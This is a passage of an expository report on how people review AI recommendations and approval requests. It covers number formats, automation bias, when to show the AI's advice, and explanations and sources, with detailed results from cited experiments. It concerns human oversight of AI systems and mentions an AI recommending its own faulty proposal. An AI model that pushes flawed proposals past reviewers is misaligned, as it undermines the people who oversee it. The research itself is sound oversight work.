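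The format can also change which mistake people make. With percentages, people often take the detection rate as the answer and overestimate the risk. With counts, many people underestimate it. In Sirota and colleagues' first experiment, 70 of the 198 people who read natural frequencies in the old wording gave the base rate as their answer. The median answer was 1.2 percentage points off, compared with 53 points among people who read probabilities, but only because the base rate in that problem (1%) happened to be close to the correct answer (1.9%). For the checker, the same mistake would give 2% when the true figure is 27%. About a fifth of the answers to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's two-figure problems, in either format, contained another mistake of this kind, which would give 18 in 1,000 for the checker.

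A reviewer who believes a flagged proposal has only a 2% chance of being faulty will probably approve too many faulty proposals. Switching from percentages to counts could therefore replace needless refusals with false approvals.

An approval screen can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the final result, such as "18 of the last 67 flagged proposals were faulty". People in the experiments had to calculate the answer because the researchers were testing whether they could. The large advantage of counts in those puzzles is therefore weak evidence that "18 of 67" works better than "27%" when there is nothing to calculate.

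### Evolved for counts, or helped by visible groups

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the advantage of counts to evolution. Humans and other animals learned about risks one event at a time long before anyone invented percentages, so the mind should be adapted to counts gathered through experience. Psychologists call this the ecological account.

*Base-rate respect* (Barbey and Sloman, 2007) defends the nested-sets account, which holds that counts help because they show how groups fit inside one another. The 18 faulty flagged proposals are part of the 67 flagged ones, which are part of the 1,000. People who do not see this structure fall back on association, and a flag is strongly associated with a fault. Barbey and Sloman connect this to a theory that people think in two ways, by association and by following rules.

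Many results fit both accounts. Sirota and colleagues found that 22.7% of people solved a clearly worded problem when it was presented in natural frequencies, but only 4.3% did when it was presented in normalized frequencies. The ecological account predicts this because nobody would count normalized frequencies in daily life, and the nested-sets account predicts it because rescaling breaks up the groups.

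Chances provide a better test. Suppose a proposal has 67 chances in 1,000 of being flagged, and in 18 of those 67 it is faulty. This describes a single proposal and counts no events, but the groups are still nested. If chances help as much as counts, nesting is probably what matters. Sirota and colleagues cite 2001 work by Girotto and Gonzalez to support this. A defender of the ecological account can reply that readers treat chances as counts, which is hard to rule out.

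The two accounts also differ on who should benefit from counts. If the mind handles counts automatically, people should need little skill or effort to use them, but if people have to reason about groups, the more reflective and numerate should do better. The numeracy result among college students fits the second prediction, and Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer likewise report in *Ecological rationality or nested sets* that individual differences in cognitive processing predict success. Experiments on a different error also fit the second account. People often judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone, and counts reduced this error only when the problem stated which group they came from. Percentages worked as well as counts once the two formats no longer differed in whether they stated the group.

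The evidence favours the nested-sets account, although the idea of two systems of reasoning is more doubtful. Replying to their critics, Barbey and Sloman note broad agreement that showing how the groups are related reduces base-rate neglect, but much less agreement that this implies two systems. If they are right about the groups, a percentage can work well as long as its group is stated, as in "27% of flagged proposals are faulty" rather than "risk: 27%".

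### Trees and icon arrays

Pictures can also make the groups visible. An icon array is a grid with one symbol for each case, such as 67 squares of which 18 are dark. Weber and colleagues list icon arrays and tree diagrams among the aids that have improved accuracy, though they also cite an exception. Both accounts can explain the benefit, since icons are separate objects that people can count, and they also make it easy to see one group inside another. McDowell and Jacobs found that counts have a smaller advantage when both formats come with a picture, which suggests that pictures provide some of the same help as counts.

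People do not always use the counts in a tree diagram. In Weber and colleagues' study, students either drew a tree or received one, and several of those who received a tree with counts wrote probabilities on its branches. The tree may have encouraged this by reminding them of the probability trees they had drawn at school.

A tree of all 1,000 proposals also contains more than a reviewer needs to judge one flag. An array of the 67 flagged proposals shows directly how many of the flags are correct. The full tree is more useful in training, where reviewers can learn why so many flags from a good checker are false alarms.

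### Where percentages work better

Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a weather forecast better when it gave a probability than when it gave a frequency. This is consistent with the research on natural frequencies, because a forecast of a 10% chance of strong wind does not require the reader to combine a base rate with new evidence, so there is no calculation for counts to simplify. Counts may even make the forecast harder to understand, because the reader has to work out which ten days "1 in 10" refers to. A finished risk estimate on an approval screen is more like this forecast than like the mammogram problem.

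Ratios of the form "1 in X" can mislead when X changes. In the previous section's example, about 1 in 450 routine edits was faulty, as was about 1 in 6 requests to share data. Someone comparing the two has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. The same rates written as "about 2 in 1,000" and "180 in 1,000" are easier to compare.

A common denominator works well for comparing separate risks but not for describing a checker's detection and false alarm rates, because there it turns natural frequencies into normalized ones. A designer therefore needs to know how the reviewer will use the numbers before choosing a format.

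### Displays of an AI's confidence

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested number formats with AI advice. Fifty people, mostly young and none with training in skin cancer diagnosis, judged whether 15 skin images showed cancer. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was right about 12 of the 15 images. Each person saw one of four displays:

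- no information about confidence
- the AI's raw confidence, such as "82"
- a calibrated figure, which the researchers had adjusted to match the AI's actual accuracy more closely, such as "72"
- the calibrated figure as a frequency: in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign

Of the four groups, only people shown the AI's confidence as a frequency were more likely to switch to its answer when that confidence was higher. When a person and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by 13 points with no figure and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency.

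It did not stop people from following wrong advice. The table covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No figure | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

These differences could easily be due to chance, and with about 20 cases per display, the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction. Across all four displays, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 53% of the time, both when it was right (154 of 289 cases) and when it was wrong (46 of 86), so they were no better than chance at telling when to switch. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% only because the AI was right much more often than they were. The AI alone would have scored 80%.

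The AI was 94% confident that one cancer was benign, although 86% of the participants had at first recognised it as cancer. A display that makes people follow the AI's confidence more closely would make this kind of mistake worse.

It is also unclear whether the frequencies themselves caused the benefits, because the frequency display also explained what the number meant for similar cases, while the percentage displays showed only a number. An evidence-matched comparison would give the same facts on both screens, for example by comparing the frequency with "the AI is right about 72% of the time in cases like this". Participants did not report understanding the frequency display any better than the percentages.

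Cao and colleagues could calibrate their AI because they had images with known diagnoses. A housing rule drafted by a language model may have no close precedents to calibrate against. In that case, "72 of 100 proposals like this were sound" is a guess, but the frequency format makes it look like a record of past cases.

### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Designers can also choose to state how often an AI is right or how often it is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 university students classify 60 images of tissue samples for a fictitious disease, with a recommendation from a simulated AI beside each image. The students only had to judge whether a sample contained more dark or more light cells. The AI was wrong about 10 of the images, all with the same mix of cells. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong,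 another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither.

| What students read | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 1.6% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 1.2% |
| No figure | 29% | 1.0% |

Vicente and Matute found that, in the second half of the 60 images, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group without a figure, while the "80% correct" group did not. They conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better. But the two groups with a figure did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that one wording works better than the other.

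Neither wording led people to reject much good advice, but the task could hardly have revealed that problem. In a later experiment, people without AI help made few errors on most of these images, so ignoring the AI would have caused few mistakes. Ignoring good advice would cause more mistakes for a reviewer who can't easily judge a proposal without help.

Earlier results conflict. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which the wording changed how people used a diagnostic aid. They also cite work by Kim and Song in which any figure, however it was worded, made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, cite an experiment in which any stated accuracy made people rely on an AI more, even when it was 50% for a choice between two options. The effect may depend on how accurate people assumed the AI was before they saw the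 figure.

Vicente and Matute also tried a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In an experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the images that the AI got wrong, while those who didn't read it made errors on about 30%. In the next experiment, with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, not a significant difference. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the same images.

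An overall error rate is the same for every recommendation, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which ones are wrong. It can make people more suspicious of all of them or make them check more carefully. Checking was easy in these experiments, because anyone could look at the cells and see which color was more common. When reviewers have to read a 200-page file to find out whether a summary is accurate, telling them the error rate may only make them more suspicious.

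## Automation bias and the timing of the AI's recommendation

In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who saw an AI's recommendation made far more errors on the images the AI got wrong than people who worked without it. The wrong recommendations must have led them away from answers they could have reached alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

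A designer who can't make the AI more accurate can still choose when its recommendation appears. Reviewers can see it alongside the case from the start, only after giving their own answer, only when they ask for it, or only for some cases.

### Errors of commission and omission

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. The checker from the earlier sections can lead to both. It flags 49 sound proposals, and a reviewer who rejects one only because of the flag makes an error of commission. It also misses 2 faulty proposals, and a reviewer who approves one because it has no flag makes an error of omission. When an AI recommends its own faulty proposal, a reviewer who follows the recommendation makes an error of commission that results in a false approval.

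Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The student also had to press the right button for each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted.

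| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Followed wrong instructions | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | no instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If the aid had failed on more than about a fifth of events and students had relied on it just as much, they would have got fewer events right with it than without it.

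The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Five other indicators could have confirmed or ruled out the fire, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of them beforehand. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, though they said in a later questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking reviewers whether they would check a recommendation is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

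Skitka and her colleagues then tried several remedies on 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" with every instruction made a significant difference to either error. Telling students that they must verify instructions did not help significantly either. Only training that explained the two errors had an effect. Students who received it made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of 6, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they made no fewer errors of omission. Adding a line such as "Please check before approving" to an approval screen is therefore unlikely to help much, even before reviewers get used to seeing it.

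Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Skitka's results suggest that awareness can reduce errors of commission but may not help people notice faults that the AI doesn't mention.

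### Withdrawn attention and reasonable deference

Skitka and Mosier explained automation bias as a mental shortcut that saves people the effort of looking for evidence. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasized trust more. In their account, people who trust a machine too much turn their attention from the underlying evidence to other work, sometimes without noticing. Because the machine is usually right, nothing goes wrong and they have no reason to start checking again. When the machine makes a mistake, they aren't paying attention to the evidence against it, even if it is on the screen.

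People can miss a contradiction because they never open the relevant display, or because they look at it without taking in what it shows. A record that a reviewer opened the source file therefore does not prove that they compared it with the summary. People can also notice the contradiction but decide that the machine must be right.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use this difference to separate weak automation bias, in which people do not check easily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The two probably need different remedies. Making the source file easier to open could help someone who never looks at it, but not someone who has read it and still believes the AI.

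Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, also listed conditions that affect the bias. It tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, and when users get no indication of confidence for each case. Workload, time pressure and the division of responsibility also affect it. An approval request combines several of these conditions, since it presents one recommended action to someone who is usually busy with something else.

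Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following a machine counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. For example, a pilot shows automation bias by following a wrong navigation instruction while the instruments visibly disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors by people whose workload made checking impossible.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much time and effort a reviewer needs to check a claim. Suppose that a full check of a proposal takes five minutes and always reveals any fault. Checking the 67 flagged proposals takes about 5.6 hours and finds 18 faults, or one every 19 minutes. Checking the 933 unflagged ones takes 78 hours and finds 2 faults, or one every 39 hours. Relying on the checker may be sensible for unflagged expense claims, but it would be reckless for an agent that could delete a hospital's records. Skitka's students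 had much less reason to rely on automation, because they could have checked it by glancing at an accurate gauge.

### Recent evidence on experts and human-AI pairs

Even experts with the right answer in front of them can leave a bad recommendation partly uncorrected. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each marked one student exercise. The exercise had five parts and already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showed which parts were correct. For about half of the teachers, the 5 was too harsh, because four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8; for the others, it was too lenient, because only one part was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

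| Average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark | 5 came from a colleague | 5 came from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 was too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| The 5 was too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away from the fair mark. After the teachers' review, the marks were still about 1.5 points or more away on average, no matter who had supposedly given the 5.

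Teachers corrected harsh marks slightly less well when the marks were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. The raw averages differ by 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The label made no significant difference to how well teachers corrected lenient marks, so they did not simply defer to AI.

The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible. That is hard to reconcile with teachers rating the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations. They also gave these ratings only after choosing their marks. The experiment had no correct recommendations and no group that marked the exercise without a recommendation, so it can't show whether teachers would have ignored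 good advice from an AI, or how far the 5 itself pulled their marks away from the fair answer.

A reviewer using an AI can do worse than the AI by rejecting its good advice, or worse than an unaided reviewer by accepting its bad advice. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Such a pair can still do better than the person alone. In Cao and colleagues' experiment on skin images, AI advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. A pair can do better than both the person and the AI alone only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

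In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, treating their judgments as independent counts that shadow twice and makes their agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is.

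### Asking reviewers to answer first

A person who sees a recommendation first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little, as the teachers may have done with the 5. One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

In a task about choosing healthier food, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested having people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. They also tested two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, showing the suggestion only on request and making people wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance, meaning that people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The result combines the designs, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

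People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An organisation that chooses its approval screen by reviewer preference could therefore end up with the one that reduces overreliance least. A reviewer who resents the extra step may also enter any answer just to see the AI's.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a related design that takes reviewers less time. In one of their three experiments, 86 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They did one block without AI and one with the AI's answer beside each pair. In another block, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it conflicted with theirs, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

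Participants made better decisions with either AI-advice design than alone, and the two designs did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The following figures come from the shares of each decision type that Kokje and colleagues report.

| Correct final answers | AI's answer beside the photographs | AI's answer shown only after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
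| When the AI was wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, the opposite of what the design is meant to achieve. When the AI was wrong, 26% of people had already made the same mistake on their own, so its answer gave them no reason to reconsider. The other 74% were right at first, but about one in six of them switched after learning that the AI disagreed. When the AI's wrong answer was on screen from the start, only 28% of final answers were wrong, barely more than the 26% of first answers that were wrong without advice.

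Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce overreliance, because people who saw wrong advice after answering accepted it less often. But in the delayed design, only people whose answers disagreed with the advice saw it, while in the other design everyone did. Leaving out the people who had already made the same mistake as the AI makes delayed advice look safer than it was.

The change is clearer in the signal detection measures from the first section, with each AI answer treated as a proposal that people could accept or reject. With the AI's answer beside the photographs, people rejected 72% of its wrong answers and 6.0% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a criterion of 0.49. With conflict-only advice, they rejected 62% and 4.3%, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.70. People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well under both designs, but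 the conflict message made them more willing to accept the AI's answers. Perhaps they took it as a hint that they had made a mistake, although the instructions warned them that the mistake could be the AI's.

The AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs of photographs, so the results for wrong advice could differ with another set. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, not border officers.

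Conflict-only advice has a particular weakness for reviewing proposals, because a reviewer and an AI that overlook the same fault will agree, and the reviewer will then get no advice. If neither an official nor a model accounts for the fact that disabled applicants may miss more appointments, no message will prompt the official to reconsider the rule.

### Advice on request

A review process can let reviewers decide when to consult the AI. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people matched 160 pairs of faces. The AI's answer was always visible for half the pairs, and for the other half participants could press a key to see it. They could look at the photographs for as long as they liked before pressing the key, and they pressed it for 26.5% of those pairs.

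Overall accuracy was again about the same. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct answer were 13% lower when people saw advice only on request, a barely significant difference. When the AI was wrong, the odds were about 40% higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Designers might expect this trade-off, since people who see less advice miss some that is good and avoid some that is bad.

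People followed the AI's advice more often when they had asked for it. They probably asked when they were unsure, and someone who is unsure has little basis for rejecting it. When the AI was wrong, people who had not asked did best. Asking may not have made the others do worse, because people are more likely to ask about difficult pairs.

This pattern can reverse depending on what information people have to request. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's judgment of whether two faces matched, and could request its score for how similar the faces were. They requested the score for only 12.6% of the pairs, and when they did, they followed the AI less often than when the score was always visible. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people requested advice when they were undecided, but requested the score when they already doubted the AI. These doubts were often mistaken. When the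 AI was right, people who had requested the score made more errors than those who saw it automatically.

A request button on an approval screen would therefore help reviewers who know when they need advice. It would do little for reviewers who are confidently wrong, because they have no reason to press it.

### Choosing which assessments to show

Designers can also show the AI's assessment for some cases and hide it for others. Hiding it could make sense if people stop working whenever the AI sounds certain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this choice at MIT with an online fact-checking task. People judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could search the web for evidence. The AI gave each statement a probability of being true, which the researchers had calibrated.

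In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's figure for every statement. They spent less effort when the AI was confident, taking about 40% less time over a statement it rated as certainly true than over one it rated at 50%. Yet they gave the AI too little weight. When its figure was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. For statements with a figure of 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

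Agarwal and colleagues trace the underuse of AI mainly to people's overconfidence in what they found themselves. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. A person may therefore do less research because the AI seems sure, yet still defer to it too little, trusting a hasty impression over the AI's figure.

To decide which figures to show, Agarwal and colleagues plotted people's accuracy against the AI's figure. Accuracy was lowest near the middle and rose towards both ends, so the curve bent upwards. When the figures are hidden, people know only the average across the hidden cases. On a curve that bends upwards, accuracy at that average is lower than the average of people's accuracy at each separate figure, so hiding the figures makes decisions worse. If confident figures had made people much lazier, the curve would have bent downwards towards the ends, and hiding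 some of those figures would have helped.

The second stage tested five designs in 80,000 decisions. In two of the designs, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's figure | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the exact figure | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three rounded figures | 72.5% |
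| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its figure | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its figure | 74.9% |
| AI decides everything (calculated, not a sixth test) | 73.3% |

Showing the AI's figure raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when they decided every case. It made almost no difference when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, because a figure near 50% is little help to people. The three rounded figures (24%, 57% and 81%) worked as well as the exact ones, so a screen may not need to show exact figures. The rounded figures were still percentages, and the experiment did not test coloured labels such as red, yellow and green.

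These averages do not separate right advice from wrong advice, but the AI's calibration lets us partly infer how people treated each. When the AI rated a statement at 81%, following it would have been right about 81% of the time. People were right 78% of the time, so they must have rejected correct advice more often than wrong advice. When the rating was near 50%, people's own research was more useful than the AI's answer.

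Full disclosure may not be best in every setting. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and a less precise one led to more accurate decisions. In the fact-checking task, showing the AI's figures reduced the three measures of effort by only 9% to 11%. An organisation would have to measure how much less its own reviewers check before deciding whether to hide anything from them.

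Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about is also a much bigger step than changing how information is displayed. It worked in this task because the researchers could calibrate the AI on thousands of statements with known answers. A draft housing rule has no known correct answer, and a model's stated confidence in its own proposal can be badly wrong.

### When reviewers cannot judge the case alone

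Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's helps them spot the AI's mistakes only if their answers differ from the AI's more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

In the conflict-only experiment, people initially disagreed with 74% of the AI's wrong answers and 10.6% of its right ones, so disagreement was about seven times as common when the AI was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, a disagreement raised the chance that the AI was wrong from 7.5% to 36%. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of error, although the AI was still right in nearly two thirds of the cases where people disagreed with it.

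Cao and colleagues' participants, who had no training in skin cancer diagnosis, benefited much less from their first answers. The AI was wrong on about 20% of the images overall and about 23% of those where a participant disagreed with it (86 of 375 cases), so their disagreement was almost no help in detecting its mistakes. A reviewer who can only guess whether to approve or reject a proposal will disagree with right and wrong advice equally often, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when that reviewer disagrees with it.

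Requiring such reviewers to answer before they see the AI's recommendation takes time and may do harm. Even the face matchers, who were right about 88% of the time before seeing any advice, kept their wrong first answer in 41% of the cases where the AI correctly disagreed with them. An official who has no way to estimate how many families a new income threshold would exclude might guess 200 and then resist the AI's correct estimate of 2,000.

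Better AI strengthens this objection. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. This division would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour without running a new experiment, and the estimate concerns statements that a model can check as easily as a person can.

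People have more to contribute when they know something the AI does not. In the radiology experiment, radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when given the AI's predictions. A caseworker may know that a claimant's hospital stay explains a missed appointment, or an official may know that the bus to the housing office no longer runs on Mondays.

A screen could prompt reviewers for that knowledge before showing the recommendation, instead of asking for a verdict on the whole proposal. The caseworker could list the facts the claim depends on and then look for them in the AI's summary. The user who wants an agent to reconcile invoices could state what the auditor may receive before seeing a request to send report.csv. Each would then have their own standard to compare with the AI's proposal, without having to predict the right overall decision.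 A separate test would need to show whether this works better than a forced verdict, using both sound and faulty proposals.

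## Explanations, counterarguments and evidence that can be checked

An AI can give a reason for its recommendation, such as "The March scan showed no injury" when it recommends refusing a disability claim. In many experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations, though many designers hope they will help reviewers reject the bad ones, since a bad recommendation ought to come with a bad reason. Explanations are more useful when they make a recommendation easier to check.

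### Why reasons persuade even when they are wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so people would gain little by copying it. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

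On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the phrases that supported its answer reached 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy on any task compared with showing only the answer and confidence. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanation seems to have changed people's criterion (how readily they accepted the AI's answer) more than their discrimination (how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones).

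On the book reviews, however, highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could already recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

One review in the experiment began with praise and ended with criticism, and the AI classified it as positive. If only the praise was highlighted, a reader could easily have stopped before reaching the criticism. The highlight was accurate, but it drew attention to the evidence for the AI's answer and away from the evidence against it.

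An AI's rationale for a proposal, like a stated confidence figure, is useful evidence only if the AI is less able to produce an equally convincing rationale for a faulty proposal.

Bansal and colleagues also highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. Highlighting it only when the AI was unsure made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A reviewer who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, although more people rated them useful.

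### When a reviewer gains by checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from checking. A reviewer can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Checking becomes attractive when it takes much less effort than doing the task and the reviewer has something to lose from a mistake.

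Suppose that 10% of AI summaries of claim files contain a fault serious enough to change the decision, and that each false approval causes 300 minutes of extra work later. Approving a summary unread then costs an average of 30 minutes. If a check never leads the reviewer to reject a sound summary, its value is:

net gain = base rate × share of faults revealed × cost of a false approval − time spent checking

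| Way of checking | Time | Faults revealed | Average saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole file | 120 min | 100% | 30 min | −90 min |
| Read a rationale without sources | 2 min | 5% | 1.5 min | −0.5 min |
| Open the pages the summary links to | 10 min | 80% | 24 min | +14 min |

In this example, only the links are worth using. But if 2% of summaries were faulty, using them would take 10 minutes of checking and save only 4.8 minutes on average. The reviewer would break even if about 4.2% were faulty.

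The result also depends on who bears the harm from mistakes. If the caseworker bears only a fifth of the harm from a false approval and claimants and colleagues bear the rest, the links again save the caseworker 4.8 minutes. It then makes sense for the caseworker to skip the check, even though doing so is bad for everyone else.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, most of whom had to work out which of four exits from a maze was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

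Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer of them in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. When the software coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, people accepted no wrong exits, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for each solved maze was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

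These mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with visible proof of the error. A rationale for a draft housing rule may contain no such proof. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy. An official can check an income threshold against the statute, but can't settle whether the rule is fair by consulting a document.

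### Sources, critiques and suggested questions

A screen can support a proposal in several ways, and each leaves the reviewer with different work to do. The examples below are about the disability claim.

| Form of support | Example | Work left for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "The March scan showed no injury." | Find the scan and check what it shows |
| Link to a source passage | The same sentence, linked to page 112 | Read page 112 and consider what other pages may add |
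| Arguments for and against | One case for refusing the claim and one for paying it | Decide which case the file supports |
| Critique by another model | "The summary omits the June scan." | Check whether the June scan exists and matters |
| Suggested question | "Did any later scan show an injury?" | Find the answer |

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared how explanations and clickable sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers attributed to a fictitious AI called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

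People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though this result is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Adding a rationale may also make people less likely to open the sources. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could easily inspect the evidence behind an AI's claims. They did so in every condition, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, which does not help when an explanation is wrong but sounds complete.

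*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested ten ways of helping people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore let people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest.

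| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 87.7% |
| People decide the 280 uncertain sentences without help | 89.3% |
| People decide them with search results and selected quotations | 91.3% |

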